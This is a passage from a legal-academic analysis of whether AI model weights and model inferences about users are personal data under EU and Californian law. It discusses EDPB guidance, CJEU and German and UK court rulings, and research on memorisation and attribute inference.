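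The authority's point about access to the training data confuses proving memorisation with reaching a person. A researcher needs that data to prove that a model memorised a phone number, but a stranger who only wants to reach the person can ring the number and see who answers.

Cost and illegality are also weaker barriers to re-identification than they looked in 2024. The EDPB observes that most documented re-identification techniques now run on ordinary hardware in reasonable time, and expects AI agents to make them cheaper still. It accepts the general rule that unlawful means do not count, because people can usually be assumed to obey the law. But it would drop that assumption where there is evidence of a concrete risk, for example because nobody enforces the prohibition or because people have broken it in comparable situations. Someone who downloads an open-weight model and prompts it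 on their own computer does not seem to bypass any safeguard.

The part of the Hamburg argument that still stands is mainly a factual claim about private people. BVDW (2025), a German association of digital businesses, asserts that there is no real-world evidence of a relevant risk of extracting private information that appears only marginally in the training data. That is probably too strong, since Pesch notes in *AI hot mess* that researchers have extracted personal contact details as well as books and software code, though she stresses that most findings do not carry over from one model to another. Still, the success rates in the studies of phone numbers were very low, and BVDW's claim is much closer to the evidence than the claim that models hold only fragments of language.

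### The EDPB's test

Ireland's data protection authority, Meta's lead supervisor in the EU, asked the EDPB in September 2024 whether a model trained on personal data always falls outside the definition of personal data. The EDPB (2024) replied in Opinion 28/2024 that it does not always do so.

Some models can never be anonymous, because their purpose is to provide information about people in the training data. The EDPB's two examples are a model trained on recordings of someone's voice to mimic it, and a model designed to answer questions about specific people using personal data from its training. General chatbots often answer such questions, so one could argue that they belong in this group too, although the EDPB did not make that claim.

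For other models, the EDPB accepts that training can leave personal data "absorbed" in the parameters. The mathematical form differs from the original text but may retain its information. Such a model counts as anonymous only if both of the following are insignificantly likely, for every person whose data went into training:

- someone extracts personal data about them directly from the model, including by probabilistic extraction
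- someone obtains such data by querying the model, whether they meant to or not

The assessment covers all means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, and must account for the model being leaked or used in unintended ways.

The term "insignificant" comes from *Breyer*, and the EDPB attached no number to it. A passage with a probability of 10^−21 per attempt, like some in the book experiments, would surely count as insignificant, because nobody could ever sample it. A phone number that appears in one answer out of a thousand probably would not, at least if the model has millions of users. The opinion gives no guidance on where the line falls in the wide range between these two cases.

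The test is very strict because the risk must be insignificant for every person, so a model fails if even one person's data can be recovered. Under the draft guidelines, if a dataset mixes personal and anonymous data and its holder does not treat the two separately, the EDPB would treat the whole dataset as containing personal data. Nobody knows how to split a model's weights in this way. On that reasoning, any model that can reliably state facts about living politicians falls under the GDPR as a whole file, even if it holds nothing about most of the other people in its training data. Those people would gain some protection, because the developer would need a legal basis to store or share the file. But someone who wanted their own data corrected would still have to show, or get the developer to find out, that the model held any.

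A developer that claims its model is anonymous has to support the claim. The EDPB suggests that regulators look at:

- which sources the developer chose for training, and which it left out
- whether it filtered out personal data or replaced names with codes before training
- whether it used training methods that limit memorisation, such as differential privacy, which adds random noise so that no single record has much influence on the result
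- what it did to stop the finished model from outputting personal data
- audits and code reviews showing that it built the model as planned
- the results of tests against known attacks, such as membership inference and attempts to make the model repeat its training text
- documentation, including risk assessments, advice from its data protection officer, and who ran the tests and when

None of these items is conclusive, and a good test result is evidence that the model resists only the attacks the developer tried. Measures that restrict output also do not stop someone who can work directly on the weights. If a regulator cannot confirm from the documents that the developer's measures were effective, it may conclude that the developer has breached its duty to demonstrate compliance.

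The documents should also include the ratio of training data to parameters. This ratio seems less useful than the attack results, because even a model far too small to store all its training text can easily store a phone number.

France's data protection authority, the CNIL, issued practical guidance on applying the test in 2025. It expects developers who train on personal data to analyse whether the resulting model is anonymous and to document the analysis, normally with the results of attacks on the model. A company that builds a model containing personal data into a system with restricted access and strong filters may be able to show that its use of that system falls outside the GDPR. This partly keeps the Hamburg distinction between model and system, but the company has to prove its claim by testing.

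### What became of the Hamburg position

On 22 May 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Cologne heard a consumer organisation's application to stop Meta from training AI on users' public posts, and rejected it the next day. The court had invited the Hamburg commissioner to give his view at the hearing. According to Pesch, a law professor who spoke to two people present, the commissioner abandoned his earlier opinion that language models are not personal data. One of the two was involved on the consumer organisation's side, and the other was an independent observer. The official minutes record that the authority made a statement, but not what it said. Pesch (2025) repeated the account in a submission to a government consultation, based on the same two witnesses.

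The authority's own publications partly confirm the change. Five days after the hearing, the HmbBfDI's *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025) told users that training data is "irrevocably incorporated" into AI models and that its influence cannot be removed. This is consistent with a change of mind, though data can influence a model without remaining in it as personal data. The HmbBfDI's *34. Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz* (2026), its annual report for 2025, is stronger evidence. It says that the EDPB's opinion, which the authority had helped to draft, "ersetzt" (replaces) the contribution made by the authority's 2024 theses. The report does not call the theses wrong, and its account of the Cologne hearing mentions no change of view about models.

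The authority has officially replaced the 2024 theses with the EDPB's case-by-case test. The claim that the commissioner gave up his opinion in open court is plausible but depends on the two witnesses.

Germany's federal commissioner has also taken a different position from the 2024 paper. When opening a consultation on AI models in July 2025, the commissioner stated that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data, both word for word and in substance (BfDI, 2025). In their presentation *Personenbezug in großen Sprachmodellen*, two of the commissioner's staff, Bortnikov and Gosten (2026), deliberately define memorisation to include paraphrases. That is the sensible definition for data protection, because a chatbot that reveals a person's illness can harm them whether or not it uses the source's exact words.

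### The same weights in different hands

The EDPB's opinion treats anonymity largely as something a developer has to prove about its model. *EDPS v SRB*, the case about the bank agency's coded comments, was decided nine months later. The law firm Sidley's note *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) explains that, as a result, anonymity depends on who holds the data and what they can realistically do with it, not on the data alone.

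A developer may be able to free some customers from the GDPR by giving its weights only to those who have no means of extracting personal data from them. The EDPB had already accepted that a model open only to a company's employees might need less testing than one available to the public, where an unknown number of people can try unknown methods. Pesch similarly contrasts a public chatbot with a messenger app that uses a model only to transcribe voice messages and is very unlikely to output someone's personal data from the training set. The Hamburg data protection authority (HmbBfDI) applied this kind of reasoning to LLMoin, a chatbot for public officials. It finished its review in October 2025 and reports that it found the filters and other safeguards adequate because only a limited group of staff would use the system.

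*SRB* helps a developer much less if it releases its model widely. The Court rejected the agency's argument that it did not need to tell people it was passing their comments to Deloitte because Deloitte could not identify them. The duty to name recipients arises when an organisation collects the data, so it depends on whether the data is personal for that organisation at that time. The EDPB also reads the judgment as meaning that data becomes indirectly personal for an organisation that is reasonably likely to pass it to someone who can identify the people concerned. A developer that publishes its weights passes them to everyone, including researchers who specialise in extracting data from models.

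An earlier case, *OC v Commission*, supports the same conclusion. In deciding whether a press release contained personal data, the CJEU considered what investigative journalists could find out, because press releases are meant for journalists. By the same logic, an open-weight model should be judged by what a skilled researcher could extract from it, and the Hamburg paper's remark that average users lack the expertise to do so would be irrelevant.

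On another view, whether a model's weights are personal data depends on who prompts the model. Suppose a model has memorised a web page with Jane Smith's phone number, but produces the number only when the prompt contains the preceding paragraph. A former colleague who has that paragraph could get the number, while a stranger who has only her name could not. The weights might then contain her personal data for the colleague but not for the stranger. This fits the EDPB's draft, which recognises that people can add information to a prompt to elicit something new about an individual. It also fits the finding that longer prompts recover much more text.

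A test that depends on what the prompter already knows is hard for developers to use. A public chatbot's provider does not know what each user knows, and has to assume that its users include friends, colleagues and enemies of the people in the training data. The prompter's knowledge matters more where access is restricted. It also affects how much the prompter learns, because someone who has to supply most of a page to get the rest may already know most of what the page reveals.

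### Training with and without a person

The draft guidelines also offer a way to separate stored information from good guesses. Under their three criteria for anonymous data, nobody should be able to isolate one person's record, link it to records elsewhere, or draw a specific and meaningful inference about a person from the data. Models do not usually contain separate records that someone could isolate or link, so whether a model is anonymous depends mostly on the last criterion.

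An inference is specific if it concerns a single identifiable person. To be meaningful, it must rely on the data being tested rather than on general knowledge, and its use must be liable to affect that person's rights and interests. In one of the EDPB's examples, someone reads that green is a popular colour and concludes that Connor likes green. The conclusion is personal data about Connor, but drawing it does not turn the statement that green is popular into personal data.

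When nobody can trace how an inference came about, as with a language model, the EDPB proposes a comparison. Call the original data D, and let D′ be the same data with everything about John Smith removed. A is the process applied to the data, which here is training, so A(D) is a model trained with his data and A(D′) is one trained without it. Then ask both models about him:

- If A(D) and A(D′) support the conclusion equally well, it comes from knowledge about people in general.
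- If only A(D) supports it, it depends on his data, and the model relates to him.

Suppose a model trained with Jane Smith's web page gives her work email address in 30% of its answers, and a model trained without it does so in 29%. Nearly all of the first model's correct answers are then guesses based on her name and employer. If the second model never gave the address, the first would have learned it from the page. This is close to the matched comparison that Cooper and colleagues proposed for memorisation, so the legal and technical tests largely agree here.

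Nobody will retrain a frontier model without the data about John Smith to answer one complaint, because it would cost too much. When the original data is no longer available, the EDPB allows the fallback of showing that the conclusion could have been drawn from general knowledge. This is easy for an email address with a standard format and nearly impossible for a phone number. Small experiments such as *Hubble*, which trained pairs of models with and without planted biographies, can show what kinds of detail survive training, but not whether a particular commercial model has kept a particular person's details.

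Another of the draft's examples favours developers. Someone uses a dataset to estimate the salary of every employee in a large organisation and is confident that one estimate is right, but cannot tell which. The EDPB does not count this as a successful inference. A stranger who gets a thousand different phone numbers for the same person from a chatbot is in a similar position, unless the true number comes up more often than any other or the stranger can easily check the candidates.

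The guidelines are a consultation draft, open for comments until 30 October 2026, and the law itself could also change. According to Stephenson Harwood's *The EDPB's guidelines on anonymisation*, the Digital Omnibus proposal would add elements of *SRB* to the GDPR's definition of personal data, a change the EDPB opposed.

### California's answer

California's Assembly Bill 1008, in force since January 2025, amended the state's main privacy law, the California Consumer Privacy Act, to specify that personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats". Its examples include compressed or encrypted files and "artificial intelligence systems that are capable of outputting personal information".

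California's wording avoids the debate about tokens and embeddings. A court need not decide whether a model stores a phone number or only the relations between its digits, because the test is whether the system can output the number. Read literally, though, the wording is too broad, because any chatbot can output personal information that a user has just typed in. Nolte and colleagues give the example of a user who asks a model to check the spelling of a CV, and they set such cases aside because the model never stored the information. The same problem arises when a model guesses an email address correctly by luck. Courts may have to limit the wording to information that comes from the model, which would bring back some of the questions the drafters avoided.

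The Californian law is also narrower than the GDPR because it excludes much publicly available information, such as what people have themselves made available to the general public. Under the GDPR, personal data remains personal data after publication. This difference matters a great deal for models trained on the web, because California's rule about models, though clearer, probably covers less of what they contain.

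### Two copyright rulings

Courts have so far said more about what models contain in copyright cases than in privacy cases. In November 2025, courts in Munich and London reached apparently opposite results within a week of each other.

In the Munich case, the German music rights society GEMA sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, which ChatGPT reproduced in response to simple prompts. OpenAI argued that its models do not store particular training texts and only reflect what they have learned from the training data as a whole. The Munich Regional Court compared the outputs with the lyrics, ruled out coincidence because of the length and complexity of the texts, and held that the models contained copies. It held that lyrics present only as probability values in the parameters still count as copies, because a copy can be one that people perceive indirectly, with technical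 help. The court also held that the copyright exception for text and data mining did not cover these copies. The ruling was open to appeal when the court announced it.

In London, the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI over Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images. Getty dropped its claim about the training because it lacked evidence that any of it took place in the United Kingdom. It still argued that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country. The High Court accepted that an intangible thing such as a model could in principle be an infringing copy. But it found that Stable Diffusion was not one, because its weights did not store or reproduce Getty's pictures and never had. The judge later gave Getty permission to appeal on this point.

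The two rulings conflict less than the headlines suggested. The Munich court had evidence that particular models reproduced particular texts. In London, Getty did not try to show that the weights contained its pictures. It argued that a model could be an infringing copy even without containing them, because training had involved copying. Neither court held that all models contain their training data, or that none do. Both rulings are consistent with the extraction research, which shows that some models contain some works.

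The Munich court's method applies fairly well to privacy. In response to the objection that a model holds only probabilities, the court asked whether the text could be recovered, and the EDPB asks much the same about personal data. The court also treated a text's predictability as central to proving storage. By that standard, reproducing an unusual sentence about someone's medical history would be good evidence that the model had stored it, while reproducing an email address in a standard format would be poor evidence because the model could have guessed it.

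The legal tests differ in other ways, so a claimant can't simply reuse a copyright argument about lyrics for personal data. Copyright protects the way an author expressed something, so a model that has learned the facts in a newspaper article but not its wording may have copied nothing. Data protection law is concerned with the facts themselves. The finding that Stable Diffusion stores no pictures therefore does not rule out that a model holds personal data. A false statement about someone can also be personal data, whereas a lyric becomes less of a copy the more the model changes it. GEMA lost the part of its claim that was closest to privacy, a complaint that attributing altered lyrics to their authors violated the authors' personality rights.

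Copyright also has no counterpart to the question of identifiability. If a model contains a copy of a song, it contains that copy no matter who holds the file. After *SRB*, a court deciding whether the same file contains personal data has to ask for whom the data would be personal, and how that party could extract it. GEMA could choose nine famous songs whose lyrics appear on many websites, while a private person bringing a similar case could test only their own details, which might appear on a single page.

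## When an inference about a person is personal data

Besides retaining facts from its training text, a model can reach conclusions about people that nobody wrote down. If a user asks about fasting hours and then about school holidays, the model may infer that the user is a Muslim parent. The second of the five premises is that such conclusions are personal data. EU law supports this premise more firmly than the one about weights. However, the CJEU first took a much narrower view, and its most far-reaching cases concern the data used to reach a conclusion, not the conclusion itself.

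### From a case file to a pharmacy order

In *YS and others* (2014), people who had applied for Dutch residence permits wanted to see the "minute", an internal document in which a case officer explains the reasoning behind a decision. The CJEU held that the facts about the applicant in the minute, such as name, nationality and religion, were personal data, but that the legal analysis was not. The Court reasoned that the right of access exists so that people can check their data and have mistakes corrected. An applicant can't check a legal analysis this way, and it thought that disclosing the analysis would serve as a right of access to government documents, which data protection law does not provide. *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2019) examines this reasoning at length.

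The Advocate General, who advises the Court before it rules, had used a person's weight to explain the distinction. A weight in kilos is a fact, and "obese" is a more subjective way of expressing a fact, but the reasoning that leads to that description is not a fact about the person. Wachter and Mittelstadt point out that the Court ruled only on the analysis and did not say how to classify its result. If the distinction holds, a model's estimate that a user is about 40 could be personal data while the computation that produced it is not.

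Three years later, in *Nowak*, the Court undermined much of the basis for *YS* by classing an examiner's comments as the candidate's personal data, regardless of what rights this would give the candidate. The Court did not overrule *YS*, so an organisation can still argue that its reasoning about a person falls outside the GDPR even if its conclusion does not.

The next cases concerned special category data under Article 9. In *OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022), the CJEU considered a Lithuanian law that required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests. An ethics commission published the declarations online, including the name of any spouse or partner. A reader who sees that a man's spouse has a man's name can infer his probable sexual orientation, even though the name is not sensitive in itself. The court held that Article 9 covers data that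 can reveal a sensitive fact through "comparison or deduction".

The Court read Article 9 of the GDPR as covering inferences about health and sexual orientation, even though the article refers to data "concerning" these and to data "revealing" ethnicity, political opinions or religion. "Concerning" suggests a more direct link, but the Court rejected the distinction because the GDPR's definition of health data uses the word "reveal", and because a narrow reading would undermine the extra protection intended for sensitive information.

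The CJEU extended this reasoning to browsing in *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), a dispute between Meta and Germany's competition authority. Facebook used cookies and embedded buttons to record its users' visits to other websites and apps, then linked those records to their accounts. The Court found that visiting a site could be enough to reveal a sensitive fact, even if the user typed nothing there. It left the German court to decide whether Meta's data revealed such facts. Article 9 has an exception for information that people have made public themselves, but the Court held that Meta couldn't rely on it, because someone who visits a website does not intend to make the visit public.

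The last case in the series, usually called *Lindenapotheke*, was a dispute between two competing German pharmacists. One sold medicines through Amazon, and the other sued because the seller had not asked customers for explicit consent to process health data. The medicines needed no prescription, so a customer might have been buying them for someone else. According to the press release *Judgment of the Court in Case C-21/23* (2024), the CJEU nevertheless classified the customer's name, delivery address and choice of medicine as health data, because "a certain degree of probability" that the medicine was for the customer was enough.

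### The rule and its limits

These cases support two propositions, which are easy to confuse:

- A conclusion about an identifiable person is that person's personal data, at least once someone records or uses it.
- Data from which someone could deduce a sensitive fact about an identifiable person, with some probability, is special category data even if nobody has made the deduction.

The proposition about conclusions rests mainly on *Nowak* and on guidance from the Article 29 Working Party, the EDPB's predecessor. The Working Party's examples of personal data included an insurer's assessment that a client "is not expected to die soon", which nobody can verify when the insurer makes it. The proposition about source data comes from the three Article 9 cases, and it also strengthens the proposition about conclusions. If a spouse's name is sensitive because of what people can conclude from it,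 it would be very odd if the conclusion itself, written in a file, were not even personal data.

In *Meta*, the Court stated that the prohibition in Article 9 applies whether or not the information revealed is correct. Wachter and Mittelstadt had already given a good reason for this rule. A company that wrongly concludes that someone is ill may treat them just as badly as one that is right. If incorrect inferences fell outside Article 9, the company could process them on the basis of its legitimate interests, and the person would have to find the mistake and object.

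The controller's intention does not determine whether data is sensitive either. Before *Meta*, several German commentators had argued that ordinary data becomes sensitive only when the controller intends to draw a sensitive conclusion from it. Wachter and Mittelstadt cite one commentator's example of a pizzeria that delivers to a centre for drug users. On this view, its delivery records are not health data unless it wants to learn about its customers' health. The Court rejected this view in *Meta*, so the pizzeria can no longer rely on its lack of intent. It could still argue that its records reveal too little about customers' health, because some orders may come from the centre's staff.

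It is much less clear how probable the deduction has to be. In 2012 the EU's General Court, which sits below the CJEU, found that a person's job as assistant to a member of the European Parliament did not reveal their political opinions. Fiorentini (2024), in *GDPR Meets Unfair Competition Law*, suggests that after *Lindenapotheke* even buying a book about a politician might count as revealing political opinions, because it could suggest agreement with the politician's views. The two positions are hard to reconcile, and the CJEU has not quantified "a certain degree of probability". *Prescription Medicines and the GDPR*, a note by the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran, emphasises a link between the product, its use and an identifiable person. That person may be someone other than the customer, such as a relative mentioned in the order.

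The Court has not directly decided whether a controller must know that its data allows a sensitive conclusion. If the controller's aims are irrelevant, its ignorance probably is too, at least when any attentive person could draw the conclusion. Meta could have drawn it by reading a list of the websites visited, and the pharmacist by reading an order. None of the cases involved a controller with no practical way to discover the conclusion, which may be the position of a developer that has never trained a probe for it.

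### A surname, a wrong guess and a group

Suppose a shop has a customer called Mehmet Yılmaz, a common Turkish name. The rule gives different answers for the name, for a guess based on it and for the general knowledge behind the guess:

| Information | Personal data? | Special category data? |
|---|---|---|
| The name on the shop's customer list | Yes | Arguable |
| A note that this customer is probably of Turkish origin | Yes | Yes |
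| The same note, when he has no Turkish ancestry | Yes | Yes |
| The statement that most people called Yılmaz are of Turkish origin | No | No |

The name on the list is the hardest case. It suggests an ethnic origin with far more than trivial probability, and after *Meta* the shop's lack of interest in his ethnicity is no defence. A literal reading of the rule would make almost every list of names in Europe special category data. A court would probably look for a way to avoid that result, perhaps by requiring context that makes the deduction more than a general association, as the declared relationship did in *OT*. The CJEU has not yet adopted such a requirement.

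A wrong guess is still his personal data, and the right to rectification should in principle let him correct it. But he might have to tell the shop his real ancestry to show that the note was wrong, which would give the shop more accurate sensitive data than it had before.

The general statement about the surname, like the EDPB's statement that green is popular, produces personal data only when someone applies it to a particular person. Wachter and Mittelstadt regard this as a serious gap. A company can build group profiles from anonymous data or other people's data, and the people it later applies those profiles to have no rights over how it built them. Wachter and Mittelstadt also describe a proposed shopping trolley that recommends products based on what is in it and how fast the customer pushes it. The trolley can influence a customer's choices without identifying anyone, so data protection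 law may never apply.

Language models learn many such general associations, for example between surnames and countries or between turns of phrase and ages. On this analysis, these associations in the weights are not personal data about future users. Applying them to a user with an account could produce personal data about that user, even if the training text contained nothing about the user.

### A right to reasonable inferences

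Classifying a conclusion as personal data gives the person less than one might expect. Wachter and Mittelstadt call inferences "economy class" personal data, because most of the GDPR's rights are weaker for them:

- **Access.** The Court held in *YS* that a full and intelligible summary of the data can be enough, and controllers may also invoke trade secrets.
- **Rectification.** The Working Party's guidance extends this right to inferred data, but nobody can easily prove that a prediction or an opinion is false.
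- **Erasure and objection.** The person's interests often have to be weighed against those of the controller.
- **Portability.** The right to take one's data to another service covers only data that the person provided, not what the service concluded from it. Wachter and Mittelstadt accept this limit, because they see the right as a tool for competition.
- **Contesting automated decisions.** Article 22 lets people challenge some important decisions made without human involvement, but it sets no standard for what would count as a bad one.

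They trace these weaknesses to the CJEU's view of what data protection law is for. Under its case law, the GDPR and its predecessor govern which data an organisation may use and whether that data is correct. Other laws, such as immigration law in the case of a residence permit, govern whether the organisation judged the person well. Someone refused a loan may therefore be able to correct the income figure the bank used, but not to argue under the GDPR that it was unreasonable for the bank to infer from their postcode that they were unreliable.

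Wachter and Mittelstadt propose a "right to reasonable inferences" to fill this gap. Before making high-risk inferences at scale, a controller would have to explain why the source data is an acceptable basis for them, why the inferences are relevant and acceptable for the purpose, and whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable. People could then challenge inferences they considered unreasonable. Because the duty would apply only to inferences made at scale, companies could experiment with a method before having to justify it.

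The scope of the right is less settled than the procedure. In the introduction, an inference is high-risk if it invades privacy or damages reputation, *or* if it is hard to verify and informs important decisions. A later passage joins the two conditions with "and". The first version would cover a correct, easily verified inference that someone is pregnant, but the second would not.

Part of their criticism is also out of date. When they wrote in 2019, it was unclear whether Article 9 covered data that reveals a sensitive fact only indirectly, and the CJEU has since ruled that it does. But the Article 9 cases decide when a controller needs an exception, such as explicit consent. They do not help someone who has consented and then finds that the conclusion about them is absurd.

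The proposed right would suit a lender or an insurer, which makes a known set of inferences for a known purpose. It would be much harder to apply to a general chatbot, because the developer would have to justify inferences it had not listed, about users it did not know, for tasks those users choose. A duty limited to the inferences that a company deliberately extracts from a model, for example to target advertising, would be far more workable, but it would not cover anything else the model estimates while producing its answers.

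### If everything reveals something

The main objection to the CJEU's approach is that it has no obvious limit. Solove (2024), in *Data Is What Data Does*, argues that machine learning can produce sensitive inferences from most ordinary data, so that "nearly all personal data can be sensitive". Most organisations would then already be breaking the law. He also considers the categories of sensitive data arbitrary. The traits in the best-known probe study illustrate his point, since age, gender, education and socioeconomic status are all outside Article 9 even though people often suffer discrimination because of them.

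His solution is to regulate data according to the harm and risk that arise from collecting, using and transferring it, rather than classifying it by its nature. A shop that uses a customer's surname to address a parcel would face few restrictions, while a landlord who uses the same surname to reject an applicant would face strict ones. For a language model, such a law would mainly regulate what the developer or its customers do with an estimate. It would restrict the estimate itself only if forming it created a serious risk.

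One reply is that the CJEU's test has limits, because it requires a link to an identifiable person and some probability. The Working Party gave a daily step count as an example of data that may reveal nothing about a person's health, but warned that such data can quickly become health data once someone can use it to determine the person's condition. This reply therefore gets weaker as the technology improves. For example, a model that could detect early Parkinson's disease from typing patterns would make every record of typing potentially sensitive.

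Advocate General Szpunar proposed a narrower test in *Lindenapotheke*, based on how certain the conclusion is given the context and who holds the data. An order for ordinary medicines allows only vague guesses about the customer's health, so he did not consider it health data. He also pointed out that a stricter rule could backfire, because a seller required to obtain explicit consent may need to ask whom the medicine is for. Fiorentini finds his test persuasive and worries that the Court's test will deter companies from using data at all.

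The Advocate General's test would have the advantage of keeping most customer lists out of Article 9, but it gives the least protection against careless guesses. A company that uses a poor method to label people as mentally ill could argue that its data allows no reliable conclusion about anyone's health. The best compromise may be to apply his test only to source data, and to treat any recorded conclusion about someone's health as health data, however weak its basis. The CJEU's rulings don't make that distinction, but it would answer much of Solove's objection while still protecting people from wrong guesses.

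Under a law based on harm, people would also struggle to prove that an inference harmed them, because they rarely know which one led to a higher price or a rejected application. Rules about categories of data apply before anyone has been hurt, and a regulator can check compliance without tracing a particular loss. Solove partly answers this by including risk as well as harm, but regulators would then have to estimate the risks of each use, and they would probably end up with lists of dangerous data and dangerous uses.

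### California's profile test

The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) explicitly includes some inferences in its definition of personal information. It covers any inference that a business draws from other personal information to create a profile of a consumer's preferences, characteristics, attitudes, abilities or similar traits.

In a March 2022 opinion, California's Attorney General concluded that the California Consumer Privacy Act gives consumers the right to see inferences a business holds about them, whether the business made the inferences itself or bought them. Businesses had a plausible argument that the right did not cover inferences they made themselves, because the Act refers to information that a business has "collected" about a consumer. The right applies even if an inference came partly from public records that the Act excludes. A business may keep its algorithm secret,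 but it must disclose the resulting inferences about the person unless it can show that an exception applies.

The Californian rule covers an inference only if it is used to build a profile, a limit the European rule lacks. In the opinion's example, a business infers a customer's full nine-digit postcode to deliver a parcel, but does not use it to build a profile. By the same reasoning, the definition might not cover a chatbot's brief estimate of a user's age to choose its vocabulary. The estimate would be covered if the chatbot saved "probably a teenager" to the user's account.

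Intention also matters more in California. Consumers can tell a business to limit its use of their sensitive personal information, but this right does not cover information that the business collects or processes without the purpose of inferring characteristics about them. The CJEU rejected almost exactly that condition in *Meta*. The Californian approach spares the pizzeria and the shop with a list of surnames, but it protects people less from conclusions that a business reaches unintentionally.

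The CCPA's deletion right is also weaker, because it covers personal information that the business has collected *from* the consumer, and an internally generated inference does not obviously fit that description. A Californian may therefore be able to see a company's inference about them without being able to have it deleted.

### Bans on making an inference

The EU's AI Act goes further than either privacy law by forbidding certain inferences outright. Since February 2025, it has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Since the same date, it has also banned systems that use biometric data, such as images of faces, to sort individuals by race, political opinions, trade union membership, religion, sex life or sexual orientation. A user's consent does not lift either ban, whereas explicit consent can lift the prohibition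 in Article 9 of the GDPR.

These bans cover what companies do with a system rather than what a model may represent. They prohibit companies from selling such a system, putting it into service "for this specific purpose" or using it to make the inference. The Act also defines emotion recognition and biometric categorisation systems by their purpose. A pattern in a model's activations that correlates with a user's anger therefore does not by itself break the ban. An employer that used the same pattern to monitor the mood of its call centre staff through their voices would break it.

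Whether the ban on inferring emotions applies also depends on the type of input. The ban itself does not mention biometric data, but the Act's definition of emotion recognition does, and the European Commission's 2025 guidelines apply that definition to the ban. Under this interpretation, the ban covers software that detects frustration from employees' voices or typing rhythm, but not from the text of their messages. This distinction is strange from a worker's point of view, since the text of a message may reveal their mood more clearly than their typing rhythm. It also leaves most of what a text chatbot estimates about its users to data protection law.

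Rules based on a system's purpose can miss harm that arises when several systems interact. *Beyond Disclosure* (KC, Neekhra and colleagues, 2026) describes a cancer survivor whose national law lets them withhold the old diagnosis from insurers. The survivor tells a chatbot with a memory feature that they fear the cancer will return, and later asks it for help with an insurance questionnaire. Its draft answers don't mention cancer, but they do mention regular hospital check-ups and a career break for health reasons. The survivor submits the answers, and the insurer's software rates the survivor as a higher risk.

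KC and colleagues call such harm compositional and define it by three conditions: each step is lawful on its own, the harm would not have happened without every step, and the result breaks the norms of the setting in which the person first shared the information and has a real effect on that person. Under the AI Act, the insurer's software is a high-risk system and the chatbot is not, but an assessment of the software would not cover how an applicant came to write their answers.

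The weakest part of the argument is its condition that every step is lawful. After *Lindenapotheke*, a reference to regular hospital check-ups is very probably health data, so both companies would need an exception under Article 9. KC and colleagues also acknowledge the objection that reusing the earlier conversation may already breach the GDPR's rule against using data for a purpose incompatible with the one it was collected for. Their example is hypothetical, and the survivor did disclose the words that revealed the diagnosis. But the example still shows convincingly that an insurer can act on a diagnosis that nobody told it about.

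They suggest that AI systems should store the context in which a user shared information and restrict the reuse of that information in other contexts. A chatbot built this way would not retrieve the conversation about cancer when filling in an insurance form. That would limit what the system retrieves from memory, but not what the model infers about the user's health during the original conversation.

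## Whether an inference the model never states counts as processing

If a chatbot provider writes "probably pregnant" in a user's file, the GDPR covers the note. The third premise is that the GDPR also covers the same estimate when it exists only as numbers inside the model, for the few seconds the model takes to reply. This is the hardest of the five premises to establish. It depends on the legal definition of processing, whether models form such estimates, and whether the estimates affect what users get.

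### What models can work out from ordinary text

Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, carried out the first comprehensive study of language models' ability to infer personal attributes from text. They collected 520 public Reddit profiles with 5,814 comments and labelled eight attributes by hand wherever they could work them out. They then gave nine models only the comments and asked for three guesses at each attribute. GPT-4 did best. Its first guess matched the label 85.5% of the time, and at least one of its three guesses matched 95.2% of the time.

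| Attribute | GPT-4's first guess correct |
|---|---|
| Sex | 97.8% |
| Place of birth | 92.7% |
| Relationship status | 91.5% |
| Location | 86.2% |
| Age | 78.3% |
| Occupation | 71.6% |
| Education | 67.8% |
| Income | 62.5% |

In one example, someone complains about waiting at a junction for a "hook turn" on the way to work, and GPT-4 places the writer in Melbourne, where drivers use that manoeuvre. Because models rely on clues like this, removing the obvious details helps less than one might expect. After a commercial tool had removed details such as place names, dates and ages, GPT-4 still got about 55% of locations right. Staab and colleagues estimate that the models worked 240 times faster than human labellers, at a hundredth of the cost.

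GPT-4 is now several generations old, and later studies have used other kinds of data. *When Ads Become Profiles* (2025) gave Gemini 2.0 Flash the advertisements that people had seen online. The model put 41% of the people in the right age bracket, about twice the share that guessing from census figures got right, and its average error was less than one bracket.

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) went beyond guessing people's traits and tried to identify them by name. They took 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, removed the direct identifiers from summaries of their posts, and gave the summaries to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent correctly named 226 of them (67%) and wrongly named 25, at a cost of $1 to $4 per profile. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that people who link to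 their LinkedIn pages are easier to find than most pseudonymous users, so the success rate would probably be lower for the average account.

Results on real chatbot conversations are much weaker. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) asked Kimi K2.6, a frontier reasoning model, to guess users' self-reported traits, such as age, gender and religion, from single conversations. It did better than always guessing the most common group for only two of seven traits, gender and English proficiency. The Reddit study used forums likely to reveal personal details and scored only what a human reader could work out, which probably explains much of the difference.

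In all these studies, researchers asked the model to make a guess or identify someone. *DAIQ* (2025), which tests whether models guess the demographics of people who ask neutral questions, does this to bring out tendencies that might otherwise stay hidden. But a model that can guess a user's age on request hasn't necessarily estimated it while answering a question about train times. Researchers have to look at the model's activations to find out whether it has.

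### Reading the estimates from activations

The 2024 dashboard study trained two kinds of probe on Llama 2's activations. For its "reading" probes, the researchers first added a prompt that asked the model about the user. Its "control" probes used the activations at the end of the user's own message. Both were very accurate, but most of that success comes from the wording of the conversations, as Garg's comparison with a simple text classifier shows:

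| Trait | Reading probe | Control probe | Wording alone | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 98% | 96% | 98% | 25% |
| Gender | 94% | 91% | 92% | 50% |
| Education | 96% | 93% | 97% | 33% |
| Socioeconomic status | 97% | 95% | 96% | 33% |

The cause is the synthetic data, in which language models played users with a given trait and made the trait obvious in what they wrote. Llama 2 may still form an estimate of its user, but a proper test would need conversations in which the wording does not make the trait obvious.

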